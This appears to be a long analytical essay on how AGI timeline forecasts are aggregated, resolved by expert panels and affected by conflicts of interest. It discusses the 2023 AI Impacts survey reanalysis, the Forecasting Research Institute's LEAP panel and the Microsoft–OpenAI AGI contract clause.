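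The best rule depends on how well founded the 0.1% answer is. If the respondent has strong grounds for near-certainty, a method that ignores the difference between 5% and 0.1% discards information. But if the respondent is overconfident, the geometric mean lets that one answer dominate the group's forecast. No track record can show which is more likely, but general doubts about people's calibration are a reason to prefer a rule that limits the influence of extreme answers.

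The geometric mean also fails for a practical reason in the AI Impacts data, because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the group's chance zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years, at least half the answers were 0% or extremely close to it.

An analyst can avoid this by capping the answers, for example by counting anything below 10% as 10% and anything above 90% as 90%. In the three-person example, the geometric mean would then be 47% in both columns, close to the average. Adamczewski found that the plain average of the real data also behaved roughly like a geometric mean with these caps. He considers them severe, because the fixed-probabilities question asks people for their 10% and 90% years, and it would be odd to then treat those probabilities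 as too extreme. But any other cap would be just as much a matter of judgement, and the choice has a large effect on the answer.

An analyst could also average the years in which each person's chance reaches 50%, but a few very late dates would dominate the result. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years. Four answers of "never" among the 875 would be enough to produce that average. The median avoids this problem and gives the same result whether the analyst combines years or probabilities.

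### How far these choices move the date

Adamczewski's recommended summary gives a 50% year of 2073 instead of 2047. It uses the median instead of the average, and it also merges the HLMI answers with the much later FAOL ones. The merging seems to explain most of the 26-year gap, because the median and the average gave very similar 50% years when he kept the two questions apart. The raw HLMI answers also suggest that using the median adds only a few years. The median answers put the 50% chance at 20 and 40 years in the two formats, compared with 17 and 34 years from the averaged curves.

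A rough calculation also suggests that merging the questions explains the move. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2110, and gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and 50% by 2110. If straight lines connect those points, the average of the two curves reaches 50% around 2080. The real curves probably flatten as they rise, which would make the date somewhat earlier. Merging the questions and keeping the ordinary average would therefore also have given a date around the 2070s.

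| Choice made with the 2023 data | 50% year |
|---|---|
| Ask for years, or ask for chances (HLMI) | 2040 or 2057 |
| Ask about every task, or about every occupation | 2047 or 2116 |
| Report HLMI alone, or merge it with FAOL and take the median | 2047 or 2073 |
| Fit gamma curves, or curves through all three points | Almost no difference |
| Take the average or the median, one question at a time | A few years' difference |

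The wording of the question therefore matters far more to the headline date than the statistics do. (AI Impacts published Adamczewski's report and announced it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in December 2024. There is only one reanalysis, although the two titles can look like two.)

The combining rule strongly affects how certain the group appears. In the averaged forecast, the chance of HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110, a span of 79 years. For FAOL, the same rise takes from 2051 to 2843. Adamczewski's merged median curve rises from 20% to 80% in only 55 years, less time than the averaged curve takes for either question alone.

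Suppose, for example, that one person is certain HLMI will arrive in 2035, another is certain of 2060 and a third is certain of 2150. The average of their probabilities reaches 33% in 2035, 67% in 2060 and 100% in 2150. The median stays at 0% until 2060 and then jumps to 100%, because only the middle person counts. Both rules give 2060 as the 50% year, but the median makes three people who disagree look like a group certain of the date. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience. For anyone planning around early or late arrival, the average is safer.

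A flat curve also makes the 50% year sensitive to small changes in the group's probability. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave 2110 for FAOL, while the published paper has 2116. The curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year in that period, so a three-point difference in the probability is enough to move the date by six years.

### What a single year leaves out

A group's forecast can be spread out because each member is unsure or because the members disagree. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance, a measure of spread:

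total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' average forecasts

The table shows three invented panels, all with an average date of 2050 and an overall spread (standard deviation) of about 20 years.

| Panel | What members forecast | Share from uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone says 2050, give or take 20 years | 100% | 0% |
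| B | Half are certain of 2030, half are certain of 2070 | 0% | 100% |
| C | Half say 2036 and half say 2064, each give or take 14 years | 50% | 50% |

A headline of "2050" would be a fair summary of panel A, but nobody on panel B thinks 2050 is possible. A policymaker should also respond to the two panels differently. Panel A's members would all change their minds given new evidence, but they have little to argue about. Half of panel B must be wrong, so it would be worth finding out what each camp believes about the technology and which camp's beliefs are starting to conflict with events.

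LEAP is close to panel C. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The split was fairly stable across the questions they report in detail. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variation on the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, and 59% on sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027 and 2030.

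The experts disagreed widely in both their written reasons and their numerical forecasts. One saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". The median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. But a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

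These results come from LEAP's first three waves, which did not ask for an AGI date, but they matter for interpreting the 2050 date because LEAP's usual method leaves disagreement among experts out of its ranges. In those waves, Murphy and colleagues reported the median of the experts' 25th percentile forecasts, and did the same for the 50th and 75th percentiles. The resulting range describes how unsure a typical expert is. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, it ran from 9% to 28%. When they pooled the experts' full distributions, which includes disagreement, the range widened to between 7% and 35%.

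If the Forecasting Research Institute calculated its AGI range of 2039 to 2065 in the usual way, and if experts disagree about AGI as much as they did about the earlier questions, the pooled range would be roughly 37 years wide instead of 26. It could easily be wider, since experts have more room to disagree about AGI than about work hours in 2030.

Disagreement is even wider in the AI Impacts data. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of the fixed-years respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Adamczewski found that the individual curves for FAOL form two large clusters by 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Averaging them gives a figure in between that few respondents hold. The published date of 2116 therefore reflects the relative size of the two camps more than what a typical researcher expects in the 2110s.

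Some of this apparent disagreement comes from the survey itself. Half the respondents answered in each format, so people who would have agreed on the same question may look as if they disagree. This is a good reason to measure disagreement within each format before pooling the answers. Answers to exactly the same question still ranged from 4% to 75%, so for differences this large it seems too strong to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided, as Adamczewski notes a purist might.

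### What to publish beside the date

Most readers will remember one number, however carefully an organiser presents the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both that and the later FAOL date. An organiser should therefore put the most important qualifications in the same sentence or chart as the date, where they are harder to leave out.

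The most useful additions to the 50% year are the years for a lower and a higher probability. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives one of these, 2075 for a 90% chance, alongside the 50% year. Adamczewski would drop the 50% year from short summaries and give only the 20% and 80% years. That goes further than necessary, because the 50% year is useful for comparing survey rounds, and a reader who sees all three years is less likely to mistake the middle one for a prediction.

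A report should also show how much individuals disagree, for example with a shaded band that covers the middle half of their curves. The bands on AI Impacts' charts are 95% confidence intervals for the average, so they show only how much the average might have changed with a different sample of respondents. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, even though respondents did not agree any more closely. A band that covered 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

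Results for each question format should appear next to the combined date, because the gap between those results is one of the few direct measures of how much the answers depend on the question. The report should also name the combining rule, say what another common rule would have given, and explain how the analysts treated "never". The 2022 analysis replaced "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given, while the 2023 analysis used 100 million years. AI Impacts says that the exact number made no difference to its results, as one would expect from a method that averages probabilities, but it would have determined the combined date if the method had averaged years.

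Finally, organisers should release the anonymised answers and the code, as AI Impacts has done for 2023. The original analysis depended on running a set of files by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski rewrote it so that anyone can change the combining rule or the type of curve and see the effect on the date.

A summary of the 2023 result that followed this advice would still fit in a short paragraph:

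The average of 1,714 forecasts puts the chance that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% year was 2040 among researchers asked to give a year for each probability and 2057 among those asked to give a probability for each year. Among those asked for the chance within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% year of 2116.

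## Letting a panel's vote decide whether AGI exists

Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, a long review of the field that ends with predictions for the next 12 months. The October 2026 edition has nine, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich also grades the previous year's predictions. He marked two of the last ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under the rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the AGI prediction has no definition attached, so it is hard to see how Benaich will grade it. Without a definition, nobody will be able to show that a grade of "partly right" is wrong.

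Probability forecasts also can't be scored until someone rules on whether AGI arrived by the date in question. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave AGI a 70% chance by 2040 would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it arrived in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not.

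The organiser of a panel-resolved question names a group in advance, and its members later decide the answer. This makes it possible to score forecasts about something as loosely defined as AGI, but it also means that forecasters are predicting the panel's opinions as well as the technology.

### Who could give the ruling

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left one person, Nick Bostrom, to decide whether AGI existed. A single judge is easy to consult and can't produce a tied vote, but forecasters have to predict his standards as well as when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks Bostrom will take three years to be convinced should answer 2048. Bostrom would turn 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then also needs a replacement judge.

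LEAP goes by the majority vote of its panel, which limits the influence of any one member's unusual standards. If 11 members each had a 70% chance of judging correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 92% of the time. With 101 members, it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. But real panelists read the same test results and commentary, so many of them may make the same mistake, and adding more members does little to correct it.

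The size of the majority required also affects the date. Suppose that four members of a five-person panel would become convinced that AGI exists in 2035, 2038, 2041 and 2050, and the fifth never would. The panel would recognise AGI in 2041 under a simple-majority rule, in 2050 under a four-fifths rule, and never if the vote had to be unanimous.

Metaculus instead applies written criteria, such as exam scores and the assembly of a model car. Forecasters can see in advance what will count, and most of the tests leave little room for opinion. But someone has to run the tests, and Metaculus must still decide whether the judges in a particular Turing test were demanding enough. A system might also pass every test on a list written years earlier and still be unable to do most jobs, and Metaculus would have to declare that AGI had arrived.

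Some questions combine a measurement with a panel. One LEAP question, reproduced in the prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, is about the percentage of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The answer will come from a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study chosen by experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute appoints. Picking a good study would be much easier for those experts than estimating the percentage themselves. Nobody yet publishes a comparable measurement of AGI.

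A hypothetical panel can also be useful. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on a survey about whether AI's contribution to AI research would greatly speed up progress. The survey had to compare models from different years, but no single benchmark did this faithfully, so it defined the comparison by what a theoretical panel of experts would conclude about the models' relative economic value after looking at benchmarks and other evidence. Respondents then know what they are estimating, but their forecasts can't be scored against the panel's verdict if no such panel ever meets.

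### The vote behind LEAP's 2050 date

LEAP's forecast for AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of such a majority at 80%.

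The dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters apply only if the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, and they leave out a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| Year | Chance of agreement by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
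| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 because the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. This assumes the conditional chance rises in a straight line between those years. If the superforecasters' chances rise at the same pace, their overall chance reaches 50% around 2054.

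The table is also approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they give it a 90%, 50% and 20% chance, in some order, of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the true median chance of AGI by 2050 depends on which expert gave which answers.

| How the answers pair up | Each expert's overall chance by 2050 | Median |
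|---|---|---|
| 95% with 90%, 80% with 50%, 50% with 20% | 86%, 40%, 10% | 40% |
| 95% with 50%, 80% with 90%, 50% with 20% | 48%, 72%, 10% | 48% |
| 95% with 90%, 80% with 20%, 50% with 50% | 86%, 16%, 25% | 25% |

The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's two answers and publishing the median of the results. Until it does, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057 are reasonable estimates, and both are better summaries than an unqualified "AGI by 2050".

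The forecast year is the year the panel agrees that AGI exists, which may not be the year it arrives. A cautious panel might take several years to accept that a system beats nine in ten professionals in every relevant occupation, since someone has to compare the system with professionals in each one. The panel could also declare AGI too early, because the question as worded requires only a single majority, even if members later change their minds. If the institute polled the panel every year, and each poll had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken "yes", the chance of at least one mistaken "yes" in the 24 polls up to 2050 would be about 21%. In practice a panel's views carry over from one year to the next, so mistakes would be less frequent but last longer. Requiring a majority in two consecutive years would screen out mistakes that last for only one poll.

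It is also unclear who would vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. To hold a vote in 2050, the institute or a successor would have to keep the panel going for another two decades and replace most of its members, and today's forecasters can't know who the replacements will be. They probably answered with today's panel in mind, which would mean they assumed that a future panel would apply the definition in roughly the same way.

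### What "23%" meant in the rapid progress question

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can mistake a forecast about a panel for a forecast about the world. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, members read three scenarios for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

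Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, noted that the question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability that the scenario will occur. Bouchard compared it with a forecast that a presidential candidate will win 55% of the national vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

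The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the point in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The post separates the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that the panel will say it was, and the share of members who will say so. In the post's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, but also to pick "rapid" mistakenly 20% of the time when progress has been slower. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

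0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

So a person who thinks there is a 23% chance that AGI exists should answer 36% when asked how likely the panel is to say it does. Even if the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI existed, the answer would be 28%.

The size and direction of the gap depend on the belief. If p is the chance of rapid progress, h the chance that the panel recognises it and f the chance of a false alarm, the chance of a "rapid" verdict is

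v = p·h + (1 − p)·f

With titotal's 90% and 20%, the chance of a "rapid" verdict (v) equals the person's belief (p) only when p is 67%. Below that, v overstates the belief because false alarms are more likely than missed cases. Above it, missed cases are more likely, so v understates the belief.

The actual question asked about the share of votes, so it needs another calculation. In titotal's example the panel has 57 members. If progress is rapid, 49 of them will pick "rapid", and if it isn't, 13 will. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

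0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel

This is the best answer if the organiser scores by squared error, as the institute does, because the average of the possible outcomes always minimises the expected squared error. If the organiser scored by the plain distance between forecast and result, the best answer would be 13 people, or 23%, because that outcome is more likely than the other. (The post itself gives 20 people, or 35%, and 11 people. Both would be right if the lower count were 11, so the 13 is probably a slip.)

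| What the person reports | Answer in titotal's example |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| Chance that the panel will pick "rapid" | 36% |
| Expected share of members picking "rapid", best answer for squared error | 37% |
| Expected share of members picking "rapid", best answer for plain distance | 23% |

If an expert expected the 57 members to vote as in the example, the published answer that 23% of them would pick "rapid" would be a prediction of about 13 votes. That is the number expected when progress is not rapid, so the expert must think rapid progress has almost no chance. Someone who misread the question could also answer 23% because they give rapid progress a 23% chance. The vote counts are invented, and nobody knows what LEAP's experts assumed about their colleagues.

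The expected share of votes does equal the chance of the event when the voters are sure to agree. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Practically all or none of them will, so Bouchard saw no way to get a probability from the answers. But under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%, the average of 100% and 0% weighted by their chances. The institute's original reading of its results would therefore have been fair if panelists were sure to agree about 2030 and forecasters knew how to get the best score. Neither condition is likely to hold for a question about which of three long descriptions fits best.

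Some evidence suggests that panelists misread the question. It took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end that panelists were predicting votes. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said publicly that he had misread it this way. The institute's staff also mixed up the three quantities. They asked for a share of votes, described it in a footnote as the chance of the panel's verdict, and reported it in the main text as the chance of the event. The white paper left out another question, on students' use of AI, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

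### The institute's correction and its defence

By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the white paper and its announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording describes the answers accurately, but readers still can't tell which question each person thought they were answering, so the 23% is weak evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

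The institute's staff defended the design, and titotal accepted part of their case. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, so an organiser who asks only for the chance of rapid progress will never be able to score the answers. A vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against, so it can reward accuracy. One of the white paper's authors gave this as the reason for what he called a "metaprediction".

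Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, gave another reason for asking panelists to predict their colleagues' votes. A stubborn panelist might say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. His own view would be of little use, but he may still have a good idea of what his colleagues will say. Asking him to predict their votes separates his opinion from his knowledge of the field. One of titotal's readers added that researchers often ask people what others think because it encourages honesty on sensitive subjects.

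titotal's objection is that one question can't separate the two. A person who gives a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may think that rapid progress is a coin toss and that the panel will judge it perfectly. Another may be certain about progress but think the panel votes at random. Their beliefs are very different, yet they give the same answer.

Karger also complained that critics had exaggerated the error's importance. The white paper had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and he thought the correction did not change them much. This is fair to the white paper as a whole, since the question was one of 18. But the error matters more to a reader interested in AI progress in general, because most of the other questions concerned specific benchmarks or milestones. The announcement had also quoted the result twice.

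The simplest fix, proposed by titotal, is to ask panelists for both beliefs. They would first give the chance that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. They would then give the chance that each option will be the panel's most common choice, or predict how many colleagues will agree with them if rapid progress happens. The institute could score the answers about the panel and publish the answers about progress. The extra questions would add a few minutes to a survey that already takes panelists most of an hour or more per wave.

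The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids some of these problems because it asks for the chance of a majority rather than a share of votes. However, the answer still combines a belief about AGI with a belief about the panel. Someone might answer 80% while thinking the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives and a 20% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't. That person must believe that AGI has an 86% chance of arriving before 2100, since (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.86. The chance of recognition by 2100 is probably above 90%, because the panel would have decades to correct a missed verdict, and this would bring the implied belief closer to 80%. Errors should matter more for the date, because a panel that eventually recognises AGI may still be several years late.

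### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, none of which described stagnation or progress that stopped well short of the slow one. In the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person roughly eight hours. It can also make three-minute songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and plan and book a family's holiday. Household robots in some modern homes make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

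As the author who replied to Bouchard pointed out, a respondent who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still say that "slow" will be the best match. The objection is about anchoring, the tendency to judge from whatever starting point a question provides. When even the slowest of the three scenarios includes working household robots, a respondent may treat those robots as the minimum and place their own view above it. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard also cited a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for his optimism about robots, who thought household humanoids were about a decade away.

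The white paper's author answered that every extra scenario makes the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. Another reader of the exchange found that claim absurd and listed several of the scenario's requirements that no system had met.

The complaint about software has weakened since then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The tasks it could do half the time must have been longer. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, so this doesn't show that the model met the scenario's condition, but eight-hour jobs no longer look like an ambitious target for 2030. The household robots are still the more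 demanding part of the scenario.

But later events can't show whether the scenarios influenced the 2025 answers. The institute could test that by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option, in which AI improves only slightly by 2030. If the rapid scenario lost much of its share, the original options had been biasing answers towards faster progress. A later study by Karger and colleagues also gave respondents three scenarios for 2030. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter's summary of the study, presents the results as estimated probabilities, with AI experts and the public leaning more towards rapid progress than superforecasters did. Asking directly for probabilities would address titotal's objection, but the scenarios could still anchor respondents' answers if the slowest one assumes as much progress as LEAP's.

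### Claims that AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, in early September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg account carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. His hint is hard to judge because the account includes no definition of AGI to compare with the model, and an AGI era could begin before any single system meets the bar. Benaich evidently did not think AGI had arrived by 8 October, since he predicted it for the following year. Without a definition, though, he and Brockman might not disagree about what Astra can do.

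The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which ran from 1 to 9 October, at least gave everyone the same definition, though that definition set a fairly low bar. Besides the 22.3% (23 people) who said that AGI exists and the 24.3% (25) who expected it within two years, Playtech reports that 19.4% (20) expected it in three to five years. The middle respondent, the 52nd of the 103, is in this last group, so the median date falls between about 2029 and 2031, two decades before LEAP's.

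If the respondents had been a panel deciding by majority vote, they would have decided in October 2026 that AGI did not exist, since the votes that it did would have been 29 short of a majority. Even if everyone who expected AGI within two years became convinced by then that it existed, the total would be 48, still four short. The remaining votes would have to come from people who expected AGI later.

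Some of the "yes" answers are hard to reconcile with others in the same poll. If AGI already exists, the methods that produced it must have been enough. Yet 23 respondents said that AGI exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough for it, so at least three people did not choose the answer that seems to follow from their "yes". They may have thought that the necessary breakthrough had already happened, or they may have answered quickly. About six respondents said that superintelligence exists, meaning a system far beyond the best human experts in a wide range of fields. If those six also said that AGI exists, as consistency requires, they make up about a quarter of the 23.

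The sample is more open to doubt than the arithmetic. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which can be posted without peer review. This rule is broader than that of AI Impacts, which relies on six leading venues, so it includes researchers those venues miss but also people with only a slight connection to the field. Of the respondents, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, and their specialities ranged from AI safety to planning and autonomous machines.

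Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the poll, says how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them. Without that information, readers can't calculate a response rate or compare the respondents with those who didn't respond. The timing may also have made people with strong views keener than usual to answer. Alliancy describes a tense period for the industry, in which an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over fears that AI would wipe out humanity.

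Even for a random sample of this size, chance alone gives the 22.3% a range of about 15% to 31%, and the unknown recruitment method adds an error of unknown size. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, interprets the poll as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. More than half the respondents wanted frontier development slowed or paused, but almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so it is unlikely that only alarmed people answered. That doesn't make the 103 respondents representative of the field, and the poll is better evidence that some researchers believe AGI exists than of how many do.

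LEAP's AGI forecast can't settle whether AGI exists, because members made it almost four months before Astra's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next wave, on catastrophes, cybercrime and other dangers, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the one after that, on health, wealth and happiness. The 2050 date therefore appears to be the panel's most recent AGI forecast.

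The institute could, however, hold the vote now. Panelists would need only about a minute to say whether any system on sale meets the AGI definition and, if not, which part it fails. Very few would probably say yes, since the median expert puts the chance of a majority doing so by 2039 at about 20%. But a yearly vote would show whether support was growing and give forecasters some evidence of how strictly the panel applies its definition.

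## Conflicts of interest: who sits on the panel and who sets the bar

If the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to vote on whether AGI exists, some members would have a conflict of interest, because they would be judging their own employers' products and would stand to gain or lose by the result.

Readers have reason to treat a date from an engineer with shares in OpenAI more cautiously than one from a professor with no ties to any company, because they can't see how either arrived at it. The conflict doesn't make the engineer dishonest, though. She may give the same date she would have given without the shares, and the professor may be wrong by 30 years.

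Whoever sets the bar has more influence than any one panelist, because the definition affects every answer. The imaginary system of 2031 counted as AGI under LEAP's definition but not under AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. A company that could choose between the two definitions could influence the forecast without persuading any panelist.

### Which way an interest pushes

Most of the interests that matter here could push a date or a bar in either direction.

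| Interest | Reason to favour an early date or a low bar | Reason to favour a late date or a high bar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | Investors may value the company more highly | Governments may regulate sooner if AGI seems near |
| A contract that depends on AGI | One party gains rights or stops paying when AGI arrives | The other party loses those rights or payments |
| Research funding | The funder is worried about AI, or pays for work on preparing for it | The researcher wants grants for alternatives to current methods |
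| A public position | The person has predicted AGI soon | The person has said that AGI is far away |
| Advocacy | An early date makes new rules seem urgent | A late date makes them seem unnecessary |

An outsider who can read a contract's terms can usually work out which way it would bias a forecast, but the effect of other interests is harder to predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and staff but also make regulation seem urgent, so a chief executive might want investors to hear an early date and legislators a late one. Advocates are also hard to predict. Someone who opposes regulation could argue that AGI is too distant to need rules, or that it is so close that a rival country will get there first if rules slow the work down.

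OpenAI's founders were already discussing financial conflicts of interest in 2015. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competing company, accuses OpenAI of abandoning its mission. In June 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving researchers shares in the start-up investor Y Combinator, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk objected that November that paying a non-profit's staff partly in another firm's stock would make their incentives less clear. In 2018 Altman wrote that he wasn't planning to take equity in OpenAI and liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", but that he might want some if the company ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

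Giving up equity removes only one of the interests in the table. A company head without shares still has a job, a reputation and a record of public predictions. People outside companies can also have a stake in their past predictions. LEAP's members would vote on whether AGI has arrived after forecasting when it will, so each could vote to have their own forecast judged correct. One vote among several hundred would hardly matter, but Nathan Benaich is the only judge of his prediction of "AGI 2027".

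### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI made large sums of money depend on whether AGI existed, and they changed the rule for deciding it at least twice. The programmer Willison (2026) traces the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting with OpenAI's Charter, which defined AGI in April 2018. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI had built AGI.

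The 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from The Verge, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with one small change, which lawyers could have disputed at length. The Charter uses the plural "systems", which could mean several specialised programs that together do most valuable work, while the contract uses the singular "system".

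The Decoder reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's board had the power to decide that AGI existed and cut off Microsoft's access. The party that would gain most from a declaration could therefore make it alone, using a vague definition.

A second agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, documents that OpenAI gave to investors set the condition that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo with a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. If the two figures belong to the same arrangement, Microsoft's return made up most of the $100 billion, and the test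 mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not have cut it off before having technology capable of paying it back.

This test had little to do with intelligence. Microsoft's target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the bar for AGI rose with the target, a system that qualified in 2025 could have failed to qualify in 2029 with the same abilities. The test also required only that a system be able to generate the profits, so the companies would still have had to agree on how much it could earn.

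By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in open dispute. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarises a press report in which people familiar with the matter said that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and according to The Decoder's June report, Microsoft was withholding it to get the AGI clause removed.

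Each side's opinion about AGI matched its financial interest, but that doesn't prove that money shaped either opinion. Many people with no stake in OpenAI shared Nadella's doubts, and others shared Altman's optimism. Some of Altman's public remarks also don't fit the financial explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that in August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", which someone preparing to declare AGI would be unlikely to say.

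### What depended on the expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published new terms that allowed the restructuring to go ahead. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration. The table shows what would have happened to each right or payment.

| Right or payment | Until AGI | After AGI | Who gained from an early "yes" |
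|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Continued | Ended, with payments spread over a longer period | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Continued through 2030 at the latest | Ended | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's programming interface through its Azure cloud | Continued | Ended | OpenAI |
| Limits on the computing power of models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI | Applied | No longer applied | Microsoft |
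| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Neither |
| Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI | Unaffected | Unaffected, though its value might change | Possibly both |

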